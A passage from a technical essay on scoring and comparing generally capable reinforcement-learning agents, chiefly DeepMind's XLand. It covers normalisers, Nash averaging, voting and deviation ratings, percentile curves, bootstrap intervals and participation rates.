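Adding C to the reference population made the standard more demanding in the earlier example, but in XLand a new agent can also lower the normaliser, because it joins as a co-player too. Suppose A, B and C earn 80, 60 and 120 points when C is the opponent. The most any mixture can now guarantee is 120 points, which C guarantees alone, so the normaliser drops from 193.75 to 120. A's score rises from 0.52 to 0.67, B's falls from 0.52 to 0.50, and C's becomes 1. An agent's validation score can therefore rise or fall between generations even if the agent hasn't changed.

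Stooke and colleagues defend the moving standard as an "iterative notion of improvement" that suits a task space where the optimal scores are unknown. They compare it to theoretical results by Garnelo and colleagues (2021), who concluded that no fixed objective is possible in multi-agent problems because finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem.

The argument is convincing for competitive games. A seeker that finds every weak hider may fail against a good one, and nobody can test this until a good hider exists. The argument is less convincing when the co-player never moves or has an unrelated goal. The best possible score on such a task doesn't depend on which other agents have been trained, and the only difficulty is that nobody knows what that score is.

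The argument also supports one part of the moving standard better than the other. When two agents play the same game, dividing both rewards by the same normaliser can't change which is higher, but adding a co-player that one agent handles badly can. The normaliser matters when scores from different games are combined into a single distribution, because it determines which games count as the agent's failures and which as its successes. An unsuitable normaliser can therefore draw attention to the wrong games even if the agents are ranked correctly on each of them.

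### Other reference scores

A different reference can make the same performance look excellent or mediocre. Suppose an agent earns 450 points in a game. With invented reference scores, the possible results include:

| Reference | Reference score | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 90 | 5.00 |
| Best mixture of known policies | 375 | 1.20 |
| Mean human score | 600 | 0.75 |
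| Agent trained further on this task | 750 | 0.60 |
| Upper limit on reward | 900 | 0.50 |

A random policy takes little compute to run, but it is a poor divisor because it earns no reward in many games. It works better as a zero point, with the evaluator subtracting its score from both the agent's score and the reference score before dividing. Suppose the goal is for the opponent not to be near the yellow cube, and random actions earn 700 points while the reference earns 800. An agent that also earns 700 scores 0.88 under XLand's formula, which subtracts nothing, and 0 with the subtraction.

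A mean human score is easy to interpret if the players had time to learn the controls and wanted to do well. A normalized score above 1 shows that the agent beat the average participant, whose score may have been far below the best possible. However, one person would need about 390 hours to play each of XLand's 11,746 test tasks once, and a reliable mean requires several people.

An evaluator could also train an agent further on the test tasks and use its score as the reference. This sets a more demanding standard for a zero-shot agent because the reference agent has practiced on those tasks. In XLand's experiment, the original agent averaged about half the score of the retrained one. Retraining took about 30 minutes per task on eight Google TPU chips, so repeating it for all 1,678 world-game pairs in the test set would take about 840 hours on the same hardware. The reference score is still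 only a lower bound on the best possible score. If the agent never finds its first reward during the extra training, the reference score may be zero on a task that another agent could solve.

If the optimal score is known, it is the natural number to divide an agent's score by. In XLand, only an upper limit on the optimum is known, 900 points, and Stooke and colleagues use it for the hand-authored tasks. Their final agent averaged 585 points on these tasks, which is at least 65 per cent of what an optimal policy would earn. The true percentage must be higher, since even an optimal player needs time to reach the objects. If the fastest route to a rewarding state took 250 steps, the optimum would be 650 points, and 585 points would be 90 per cent of it. The upper limit does not depend on any agent, so it stays valid when better policies are found.

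The limit can vary between tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a trial lasts between 75 and 300 steps depending on the task, so a reward of 60 could be nearly perfect or quite poor. AdA's developers therefore used normalised thresholds to filter its training tasks.

Some benchmarks take their reference scores from the agents being compared. AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, divides each score by the mean score of all the models in that environment. Other studies set the lowest score on a task to 0 and the highest to 1. Both methods are convenient, but adding an agent can change the other agents' results. If three agents score 40, 50 and 60 on a task, their scaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. When a fourth agent scores 160, the second agent drops from 0.5 to 0.08 and the third from 1 to 0.17.

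### Nash averaging

XLand's normaliser is easy to confuse with Nash averaging because both use Nash equilibria. XLand calculates an equilibrium for each game, divides the game's rewards by the equilibrium's value, and then counts all games equally. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced Nash averaging, which calculates a single equilibrium for the entire table of results and uses it to weight each task and agent.

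The method works as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per agent and one column per task, scaled to a common range.
2. Treat the table as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses an agent and wants a high score, and the other chooses a task and wants a low score. Both may choose mixtures.
3. Find the equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weights most evenly.
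4. Calculate each agent's average score using the equilibrium weights on the tasks.

The purpose is to keep redundant tasks from distorting the result. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents and three tasks, then add task 3b, a minor variant of task 3.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
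| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding a task that measures almost nothing new reverses the order of the agents.

Solving the imaginary game for the first three tasks gives a weight of 0.70 on task 1, 0.30 on task 3 and zero on task 2. With these weights, A and C tie at 85.06 and B has 85.00. Task 3b gets no weight when it is added, so all three results stay the same. If it were an exact copy of task 3, the two would share the 0.30 weight and the results would still not change.

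XLand's normaliser has the same property within a single game. A second copy of co-player X would not lower anyone's guaranteed reward, and a second copy of agent A would not raise the normaliser. This does not hold across games. If the generator produces many variants of an easy game, each counts separately in the distribution of scores.

The example also shows that small changes in scores can shift Nash averaging's weights sharply. If A's score on task 3 drops from 76 to 75, a difference that could easily be noise, the weights on the agents jump from 0.61 for A and 0.39 for C to 1 for B. The weights on the tasks change from 0.70, 0 and 0.30 to about 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37, so task 2 goes from irrelevant to almost a third of the evaluation. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump. They show that weights computed from a slightly inaccurate table are still nearly optimal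 for the accurate one, but the two sets of weights can be very different.

On larger tables, the method can give no weight to most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and it gave weight to only four games. Four agents tied for first place. When they added a random policy and human scores, the method again selected four games, but only Breakout was selected both times.

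Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier analysed 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games and found that the human tied with the best agents. They concluded that agents appeared better than humans on Atari because the collection contained too many games that suited the agents. This may well have been true in 2018, but the later results show that such a conclusion can depend heavily on which agents are compared.

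Nash averaging would fail on XLand's test set because the imaginary player choosing the tasks would put all the weight on the impossible games, giving every agent a Nash average of zero. Removing the impossible games would solve this unless a remaining game was too hard for every current agent, since that game would have the same effect.

The method also still needs a normaliser. Lanctot and colleagues say that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to Skiing because its scores are so low. Since the equilibrium determines the weights, the evaluator can't give more weight to tasks that matter more in practice.

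### Voting and later game-theoretic ratings

Lanctot and colleagues propose a method that avoids normalisers. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order of the agents within a task matters, so one task can award at most 10 points and another 10,000 without affecting the result.

Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which starts by comparing every pair of agents. The margin between two agents is the number of tasks on which the first does better minus the number on which the second does. If one agent has a positive margin over every other, it wins. Otherwise, the rule treats the margins as payoffs in a two-player game and gives each agent its probability in the equilibrium. To produce a full ranking, they remove the winners and repeat the procedure with the remaining agents.

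On the Atari data, the Rainbow agent came first under all nine voting rules tested. Adding the random policy and the human scores hardly changed the order of the original eight agents. Voting addresses two of Nash averaging's weaknesses, since every game counts and the result depends less on which agents are included.

The choice of method made a similar difference for language models. Lanctot and colleagues used AgentBench results for 25 models from 2023. Nash averaging put 86.5 per cent of the weight on web shopping, the only environment in which GPT-4 was not first, 13.5 per cent on a household task, and none on the other six environments. GPT-4 therefore tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 came first under the voting rules, as it did in AgentBench's own overall score.

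Voting does not protect against redundant tasks, however. In the example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A is ahead of both other agents on tasks 1 and 2, and C is ahead on task 3, so A wins by two votes to one. Task 3b adds another vote for C, and all three agents tie. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they regard invariance to copies of tasks as too restrictive. It would leave the evaluator no way to give some tasks more weight. Their preferred rule does protect against copies of agents, so a developer can't change the ranking by entering ten versions of the same model.

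Rankings also ignore the size of a difference, which is a more serious problem for measuring general capability. Suppose one agent earns 500 points on each of 100 games, while another earns 501 points on 51 of them and nothing on the other 49. The second agent wins the vote 51 to 49 despite failing completely on almost half the games. XLand's first aim was to minimize such failures. Voting does handle impossible games well, however, because all agents tie on them and the margins don't change.

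*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends equilibrium-based ratings to games with more than two players and partly shared interests. Earlier ratings that were unaffected by copies worked only for two players with directly opposed interests. Games with more players can have many separate Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute and lead to different ratings.

Marris and colleagues' main example is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt. Its ratings treat only the models as players. Marris and colleagues argue that the prompt should count as a third player, with a reward that might favour difficult prompts or prompts that distinguish well between models. Anyone can submit prompts, so under the ordinary rating someone could improve a model's position by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well.

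Deviation ratings use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint lottery over all players' choices in which no player can expect to gain by ignoring the lottery and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always choosing that model instead of following the lottery. Ratings are never above zero, and higher is better. Several lotteries may qualify, so the method finds one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the corresponding ratings, and repeats this for the rest. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when someone adds copies of an existing choice. Ordinary linear programming is enough to calculate them.

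This approach would suit XLand's cooperative and mixed games better because it doesn't assume that every co-player is hostile. It would also remove some differences between scoring systems, since adding 100 points to every agent's reward in a given situation leaves the ratings unchanged. But multiplying all the rewards in one game by ten could still change the ratings, so an evaluator would need to put the games on a common scale first.

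## Summarising thousands of scores and comparing agents

Normalisation gives an agent a separate score for every test game. XLand's test set has 1,678 world-game pairs, so anyone comparing two agents has to summarise two long lists of scores without hiding either agent's failures.

### The percentile curve

Stooke and colleagues sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and report the score at each whole percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. The score at percentile 0 is the agent's worst, and the score at percentile 50 is its median. The agent matches or exceeds its 10th-percentile score on about nine games in ten. The percentile at which scores rise above zero shows participation, the share of games on which the agent scores above zero.

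The curve stops at the median because the XLand project prioritises broad ability over narrow skill. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on 40 per cent of the games and zero on the rest, while a generalist scores 0.5 on every game. On a full curve, the generalist would be ahead up to the 60th percentile and the specialist ahead above it, so neither would be better throughout. On XLand's half curve, the generalist is better throughout because the specialist scores zero at all 51 percentiles from 0 to 50.

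This summary ignores progress on the half of the games where an agent scores best. That matters little in XLand. The final agent's median was 112 per cent, so the ignored scores were all at least that high, and they depend heavily on how weak the reference policies were.

Sorting also hides which game each score came from. Suppose one agent scores 0.2 on hide and seek and 0.9 on capture the flag, and another scores 0.8 and 0.1. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first agent's scores are 0.2 and 0.9, and the second's are 0.1 and 0.8. The first agent therefore has the higher curve, although it is much worse at hide and seek. Seeing which games an agent does badly on, rather than just how many, requires a breakdown by type of game.

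### When one agent counts as better

Stooke and colleagues use Pareto dominance to compare agents: one agent is better than another if it scores at least as high at every percentile and strictly higher at one or more. This avoids having to decide how much a failure on one game should weigh against a success on another, but it often leaves two agents unranked.

Take two agents and ten tasks, with invented scores:

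- Agent A scores 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.
- Agent B scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8.

With ten tasks, the 10th percentile can be taken as the lowest score, the 20th as the second lowest and the 50th as the fifth lowest. (Other conventions interpolate between neighbouring scores, which matters for ten tasks and hardly at all for a thousand.)

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
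|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20th percentile | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50th percentile | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Agent A has the higher mean and median. Agent B has the higher 10th and 20th percentiles, because A fails completely on two tasks. Neither agent dominates the other, and XLand's aims do not determine which is better.

Cutting the curve at the median can also produce a ranking that many people would dispute. Suppose agent C scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 on four tasks and 0.6 on the other six. It matches B on the four lowest scores and beats it on the fifth, so C dominates B on the half curve. Yet B has the higher mean, 0.55 against 0.52, because it scores higher in the half that the curve leaves out.

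Crossing curves are common in real data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value. A performance profile contains the same kind of information as a full percentile curve, with the axes exchanged. One profile lying above another is the counterpart of Pareto dominance, which they found is rare with many tasks. On 55 Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores of at least twice the human level, but worse at reaching lower ones.

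Requiring agreement at more points makes a verdict rarer still. If two agents are equally good and chance alone decides who is ahead at each percentile, the same agent will lead at all three of three independent points a quarter of the time, and at all of 51 independent points practically never. Neighbouring percentiles tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure for 51 points is much higher, but it cannot be higher than the figure for any three of those points.

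### How XLand used the curve

From the third generation on, agents were compared during training at only three percentiles of their validation scores: the 10th, 20th and 50th. One agent could replace another only if it scored at least as high at all three and the sum of its three scores was more than 1 per cent higher.

The condition on the sum keeps the system from replacing agents over tiny differences, but it favours gains at the median, where scores are larger. If an agent has scores of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, a rival needs a total above 1.414. A 5 per cent gain at the median, from 0.80 to 0.84, is enough to meet this condition, but a 5 per cent gain at the 10th percentile, from 0.20 to 0.21, is not.

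Stooke and colleagues could not rely on dominance to choose the next generation's teacher, because several agents in a population may be undominated. They chose the agent with the highest participation in the first two generations and the agent with the highest 10th-percentile score in later ones.

On the test set, the 10th percentile rose from 23 per cent after the second generation to 82 per cent after the fifth, so the final agent could guarantee at least 82 per cent of the reference score on about nine tenths of the test games. The median rose from 79 to 112 per cent over the same period, so reporting only the median would have hidden most of the change. Some of the increase came from a change in the training reward. The first two generations trained with self reward-play, which gives an agent no reason to keep its goal satisfied, and the third quickly overtook them once it trained on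 the ordinary reward.

Stooke and colleagues also used the 10th percentile to test which parts of their training method mattered. In a setup similar to the third generation's, each agent trained for 20 billion steps, and for the first 4 billion it also learned to imitate a teacher trained with self reward-play.

| What the researchers removed | What they compared it with | Loss at the 10th percentile |
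|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, replaced by a simple sweep across eight agents | the full method | about 20 per cent |
| The goal-attention network as well, replaced by a simpler one | the method without population-based training | about a further 30 per cent |
| The filter that selects training tasks by difficulty | the method with "other aspects constant" | about 65 per cent |

The researchers removed population-based training and the goal-attention network cumulatively. If the 30 per cent loss is relative to the score left after the first removal, 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) of the original score remains after both. The wording is less clear about the filter. If they removed it from the full method, 35 per cent of the score remains, and the filter mattered more than the other two parts combined. If they removed it after the other two, only about 20 per cent of the original score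 remains, and the filter's separate contribution is harder to judge.

The plots show the median agent of each population with a band from the worst agent to the best. This band isn't a confidence interval, and the eight agents are far from independent repetitions because population-based training copies weights between them. A loss of 65 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but a loss of 20 per cent could be partly due to a lucky or unlucky population.

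In a further experiment, the researchers used the same measure to check whether starting a new generation helped. They kept training the fourth generation and compared it with the fifth. The fifth reached higher 10th percentiles, both for the best agents and on average, even when the fourth had trained for just as long.

### AdA and the 20th percentile

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* summarises an agent's scores on 1,000 test tasks with a single percentile, usually the 20th. The paper treats this figure as a guarantee, because an agent with a 20th percentile of 0.5 scores at least 0.5 on 80 per cent of the tasks. An average would reward large gains on a few outliers. AdA's developers report that their results hold across a range of percentiles.

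AdA's results show how much depends on the choice. According to the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the single-player agent obtained some reward on 88 per cent of the test tasks when it had only one trial, and scored above 0.8 on 40 per cent of them. Its 20th percentile was just 0.04. After 13 trials, the 20th percentile was 0.61 and the share of tasks with a score above 0.8 had grown to 72 per cent. (A score of 1 equals the best result of a version of AdA that trained further on the test tasks.)

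The same set of scores produces both the 0.04, which suggests near-total failure, and the 40 per cent, which suggests a capable agent. The agent earned nothing on 12 per cent of the tasks, so XLand's 10th percentile would have been zero here. It would also be zero for any other agent that earned nothing on more than a tenth of the tasks, however well it did on the rest. A percentile is useful for tracking progress only if it lies above the share of tasks on which the agents score nothing.

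The developers often plot the median and the 20th percentile side by side. Larger networks and longer memories improved both, especially the 20th percentile. Training with the help of a smaller teacher agent also improved both. The developers conclude that larger models adapt to a broader range of tasks. This is plausible, but the effect on the 20th percentile may be clearer partly because a median already close to 1 has little room to rise.

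AdA's developers also needed a single number to choose training settings. On the hand-authored tasks, they calculated the median score at six trial counts from 1 to 13 and looked for Pareto improvements across these medians. They then combined the medians into one score using Nash averaging, on the grounds that two agents would tie if neither dominated the other. This is not always true. In the three-agent example from Balduzzi and colleagues, no agent dominates another, yet B's Nash average is 85.00 and the other two have 85.06. The method can also ignore most of the data. If every agent scores lowest with one trial and nobody rescales the results, all the weight goes to the one-trial scores, and improvement over later trials has no effect on the choice of settings.

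### The statistical advice behind it

The AdA paper cites Agarwal and colleagues for its use of percentiles, but their advice is broader and doesn't single out the 20th percentile. They are mainly concerned that researchers compare training algorithms using only a few runs, with a new agent trained from scratch in each.

They tested this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of practice. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times and drew small groups of runs at random to see what a study with 3, 5 or 10 runs might have reported. The median scores varied so much that an algorithm called DER may be better than OTR, contrary to the published figures. Reliable comparisons of medians needed roughly 50 to 100 runs, but most published studies had used 3 or 5.

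The median was also biased in small samples. The expected median for the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, performance profiles and some alternatives to the mean and median. One alternative, the interquartile mean, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. For the ten-task example, it is 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B. A's two complete failures fall in the discarded lowest quarter, so the interquartile mean doesn't reflect them and is a poor choice if the aim is to minimise such failures.

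The optimality gap, another of their measures, is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, ignoring any excess above it. With a target of 1, the gap is 0.23 for A and 0.45 for B, so A does better. With a target of 0.5, it is 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B, so B does better. This measure comes closer to XLand's first aim if the evaluator sets the target at the level of performance that counts as adequate. They also suggest reporting the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, which is 80 per cent for A against B and would be the same however narrowly A won its eight tasks.

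These measures can also rank real algorithms differently. On the full Atari benchmark, the order of the algorithms changed between the median, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. Agarwal and colleagues consider the best choice of measure an open question.

### What a low percentile depends on

A low percentile can be more sensitive than a mean to the mix of test tasks, which evaluators choose. Suppose an agent scores 0.1 on one difficult type of game and 0.8 on all others. If the difficult type makes up 8 per cent of the test set, the 10th percentile is 0.8. If it makes up 12 per cent, the 10th percentile drops to 0.1, while the mean falls only from 0.74 to 0.72. Impossible tasks have a similar effect. No agent earned any reward on about 5 per cent of XLand's test tasks, so the 10th percentile of the whole set is roughly the 5th percentile of the solvable tasks.

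Running too few episodes per task makes low percentiles come out too low, because the lowest scores tend to come from tasks where the agent was unlucky. If an agent's true score is 0.6 on every task and single episodes vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.2, the measured 10th percentile would be about 0.34 with one episode per task and about 0.57 with 100. Adding tasks does not remove this error, and neither does computing a confidence interval from the same noisy scores. XLand's formula adds a similar bias by taking the minimum over co-players. The lowest of seven noisy averages with the same true value lies, on average, about 1.35 standard deviations below that value. The reference scores contain comparable errors, which may cancel some of this bias.

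The seven versions of each world-game pair are not independent, either, so the precision of a percentile depends more on the 1,678 pairs than on the 11,746 tasks. In a random sample of n independent games, the share that falls below the true 10th percentile has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

With n = 1,678, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about the 8.6th to the 11.4th percentile of the measured scores. With n = 11,746, the interval would run only from about the 9.5th to the 10.5th. Treating all the tasks as independent could therefore make the result look more than two and a half times as precise as it is.

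### Putting an interval on a percentile

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula, by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one. For XLand, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,678 world-game pairs at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37 per cent won't appear at all.
2. For every pair drawn, keep the results with all seven co-players together.
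3. Calculate the normalised scores, sort them and note the 10th percentile.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the noted values.

Pairs that share a game should also stay together. To compare two agents, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and records the difference each time, which removes the variation caused by drawing an easy or difficult set.

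Agarwal and colleagues instead keep the tasks fixed and bootstrap over the training runs within each task, because they want to know whether an algorithm would do as well if someone trained it again. The XLand claim concerns a particular trained agent and a vast space of games, so an evaluator needs to resample the games. The resulting interval gives no evidence about whether repeating the five generations of training would produce an equally good agent.

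The same choice of what to resample arises in studies of language-model agents from 2025 and 2026. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) evaluates agents on 168 AppWorld tasks but resamples the 56 scenarios they belong to, because the three variants of each scenario share a world state. This is very similar to keeping XLand's seven co-players together. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also resamples tasks rather than single attempts, because repeated attempts at a task share a goal, tools and an environment.

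*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a formula that shows how large the error can be. With m training seeds, K environments per seed and N trajectories per environment, the variance of the mean score is

σ²(seed)/m + σ²(env)/(mK) + σ²(traj)/(mKN)

A bootstrap that treats all mKN trajectories as independent instead divides all three variances by mKN. With 5 seeds, 10 environments and 20 trajectories, and each σ² equal to 0.01, the correct standard error is 0.047, while the naive one is 0.005. To correct this for agents that operate software, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes resampling the scenarios within each application, then the configurations within each scenario, and then the individual runs.

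Some intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks or from repeated runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) resamples complete working sessions on fourteen fixed tasks, so its intervals apply only to those tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning machine-learning models, resamples tasks within each research category to measure how much the results depend on the choice of tasks, and separately reports the spread over three repeated runs. It ran agents accessed through a commercial interface only once, so their intervals don't include variation between runs. Resampling within categories could also work for XLand, since its test set has fixed numbers of games for each range of competitiveness and balance.

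Results can vary substantially between runs even when nothing has changed. "Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses" reports running an identical system twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The average success rate was the same, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points, so the paper treats differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

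### One number or a curve

Many recent benchmarks still report averages. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) compares two versions of an agent's supporting software by resampling the tasks in every benchmark, calculating each benchmark's score and averaging across benchmarks, which gives a single difference with an interval. Averages are more practical than percentiles when tasks are pass or fail, because with one attempt per task every percentile is either 0 or 1, and even four attempts allow only five different scores per task.

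*Agentick* (2026) has 37 types of procedurally generated task, each with four difficulty levels and 25 seeds per level. It reports average success at each difficulty level.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (SFT-250k) | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| Reinforcement learning agent (PPO 2M) | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
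| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |

Dominance across the four difficulty levels ranks five of the six pairs of agents. It doesn't rank GPT-5 mini against the reinforcement learning agent, because the reinforcement learning agent is ahead on easy tasks and behind at every other level. Their averages over the four levels are close, at 0.31 for GPT-5 mini and 0.29 for the reinforcement learning agent, even though their performance on harder tasks differs greatly. Unlike a percentile, a difficulty level also refers to the same tasks for every agent. But the benchmark's designers have to define the levels in advance, whereas a percentile curve can be computed from the scores alone.

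The best argument for a single number is that someone eventually has to choose an agent. XLand's researchers described performance with 51 numbers, but from the third generation on they picked the best agent of each generation by its 10th percentile. AdA's developers also reduced their Pareto comparison to one score. Fixing the number in advance also prevents people from picking a convenient one afterwards, since when two agents' curves cross, supporters of either can find a percentile at which it leads.

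The curve is better evidence for a claim of general capability, though, because such a claim is about how performance varies across the task space. The curve should have an interval at each percentile. A claim that one agent dominates another needs more, because 51 separate intervals don't show how likely it is that one agent does at least as well as the other at every percentile. The paired bootstrap can estimate this directly as the share of resampled test sets in which that happens.

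You can't choose between agents A and B from a curve alone, because the choice also depends on the consequences of failure. If a complete failure would do serious harm and nobody can step in, B is safer despite its mediocre scores. A is better if another agent can take over the two tasks that A fails. Someone who saw only the means of 0.77 and 0.55 would not know that the consequences of failure matter to the choice.

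## Counting the tasks on which an agent scores at all

Besides percentile curves, Stooke and colleagues report participation, the percentage of tasks in which the agent gets a non-zero reward. The best-known claim about XLand, that the final agent scored on every test task that humans can solve, is about participation.

### How little participation requires

An agent participates in a task if it is rewarded on at least one of the 900 steps, which is 0.11 per cent of the maximum reward. If the goal is to be near the yellow sphere, an agent that happens to run past the sphere participates, and so does one that reaches it within ten seconds and stays there.

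The rate also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If the agent has a probability q of obtaining some reward in one episode, its probability of doing so at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If an agent has a probability q = 0.05 of scoring in each episode of a task, its chance of scoring at least once is 5 per cent in one episode, 40 per cent in ten and 99 per cent in a hundred. Two participation rates are therefore comparable only if both agents played the same number of episodes per task.

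Counting games instead of tasks can change the result too. XLand's normalised score for a game is based on the least helpful co-player, so it is above zero only if the agent scores with that co-player. Suppose an agent scores in every game with six of the seven test co-players and never with the seventh. It participates in 86 per cent of the tasks, but its normalised score is zero in every game.

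### Participation as a training target

The XLand project's first aim was for agents to fail completely on as few tasks as possible, and participation measures this directly. Participation also tracks progress early in training, while the 10th percentile is still zero, because it rises each time the agent scores on a new task.

In the first two generations, participation on the validation tasks decided which agents survived and which became teachers. The reward in those generations, self reward-play, also encouraged it by giving a point for every switch of the goal between unsatisfied and satisfied. The training algorithm ignores everything after the next switch, which teaches the agent to bring about each switch as quickly as possible. Two short sequences show the difference from ordinary reward:

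| Goal satisfied at each step | Ordinary reward | Self reward-play | Participates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 5 | yes |

Stooke and colleagues explain that ordinary reward discourages exploration. The agent can't see its reward, so whenever it moves an object it risks undoing a success it doesn't know about. Self reward-play rewards the agent for changing things, so the agent is more likely to come across a rewarding state.

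They tested this by training agents from scratch with a varied set of co-players. With the full method, participation reached 84 per cent after 16 billion steps, less than a tenth of the final generation's training. Participation fell substantially as they removed the filter that selects training tasks by difficulty, then the rule that ignores everything after a switch, and then self reward-play itself. With all three removed, the agent learned nothing useful.

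In the main experiment, participation on the test set was 91 per cent after the second generation and 95 per cent after the fifth. (A chart in DeepMind's announcement gives 94 per cent, probably because it stops at 152 billion steps of training instead of 200 billion.) The agents trained on neither the test games nor the test worlds, so the 91 per cent is evidence of generalisation. But participation is also the measure on which these agents look best, because their reward and selection both favoured it. Over the next three generations, the 10th percentile rose from 23 to 82 per cent of the reference score, while participation rose by only 4 points. Most of the improvement was on tasks where the agent already scored something, and participation doesn't measure that.

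### From 95 per cent to every solvable task

Five per cent of the 11,746 test tasks is about 590 tasks. If an agent that fails with one co-player fails with all seven, this corresponds to about 84 of the 1,678 world-game pairs. DeepMind's announcement calls the failed tasks "a handful". Stooke and colleagues inspected them and found four kinds:

- tasks that require the agent to put the opponent on a floor of a particular colour;
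- tasks that require the agent to make a co-player hold an object;
- one task in which a rare physics bug placed the necessary object outside the reachable area;
- one task that requires the agent to put a co-player on a given floor, expressed through a combination of two predicates.

They conclude that not even a human could solve these tasks. The agent participates in 100 per cent of the tasks that remain after all four kinds are removed.

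There are good reasons to remove these tasks. No player can reach an object outside the playable area. A co-player that never moves will never pick anything up, and the agent has no way to make it do so. The co-players also can't see the agent's goal, so even one disposed to help wouldn't know what to do.

The researchers drew up the list after seeing the results, by looking for what the failed tasks had in common, and this can only raise the score. A rule fixed in advance would apply to successes as well. For example, it might remove every task in which all the options depend on where a co-player stands, including any on which the agent scored because the co-player happened to move onto the right floor.

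The argument for impossibility is also stronger for tasks about what a co-player holds than for tasks about which floor it stands on. Stooke and colleagues write that making a co-player hold something is impossible without its cooperation, but they write only that the floor task "can also be impossible" given the physics. Five of the seven test co-players are trained agents that react to their surroundings, and players in XLand can push each other, as the researchers observed in a game about holding a hilltop. A clever player might therefore be able to get such a co-player onto the right floor by blocking, pushing or luring it. The researchers base their judgement on the rules and the physics, and describe no attempts by human players to solve the excluded tasks.

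Three of the four kinds also involve getting another player to do something. The agent seems weak at this even when success is possible, since it failed a hand-authored task in which the co-player follows the agent around and the agent only has to lead it to the right floor.

Correcting a few exclusions would hardly change the percentage. If 59 of the 590 excluded tasks were solvable after all, participation in solvable tasks would be 11,159 out of 11,218, or 99.5 per cent. But the agent would no longer participate in every solvable task, and its failures would all be of one type. An agent that almost never fails at random but always fails at influencing others has a specific gap in its abilities, which a rate of 99.5 per cent would make easy to overlook.

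An evaluator could avoid most of this dispute by having people classify every task as possible or impossible before any agent plays it, using only the goals, worlds and co-players. Publishing the rate both with and without the impossible tasks would let readers judge how much it depends on the classification.

### The missing baseline

A policy that ignores its goal will also score on some tasks. If the goal is for the black cube not to be near the purple sphere, and the two start far apart, the agent is in a rewarding state before it acts. XLand's logical check for trivial goals doesn't catch this goal. During training, a filter could reject tasks where random actions did well, but the rules for building the test set include no such filter.

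A rough calculation suggests that free rewards could be common. Suppose half of all predicates are negated, every negated predicate holds at the start, and no other predicate does. A goal with one option of three predicates is then satisfied at the start one time in eight, because all three have to be negated. A goal with three options of one predicate each is satisfied seven times in eight. The average over the nine combinations of one to three options and one to three predicates per option is 45 per cent, so a policy that never moved would participate in almost half the tasks. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the search procedure that builds the games changes how often predicates are negated, and some negated predicates, such as "the opponent does not see me", may be false at the start.

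Stooke and colleagues give no participation rate in their main text for a random or motionless policy on the test set. It should have been easy to obtain, because both policies belong to the reference population for the test normaliser and so must already have played every test game in the agent's position. They also calculated how many predicates have to change in each task before any option is satisfied, and every policy participates in the tasks where this number is zero.

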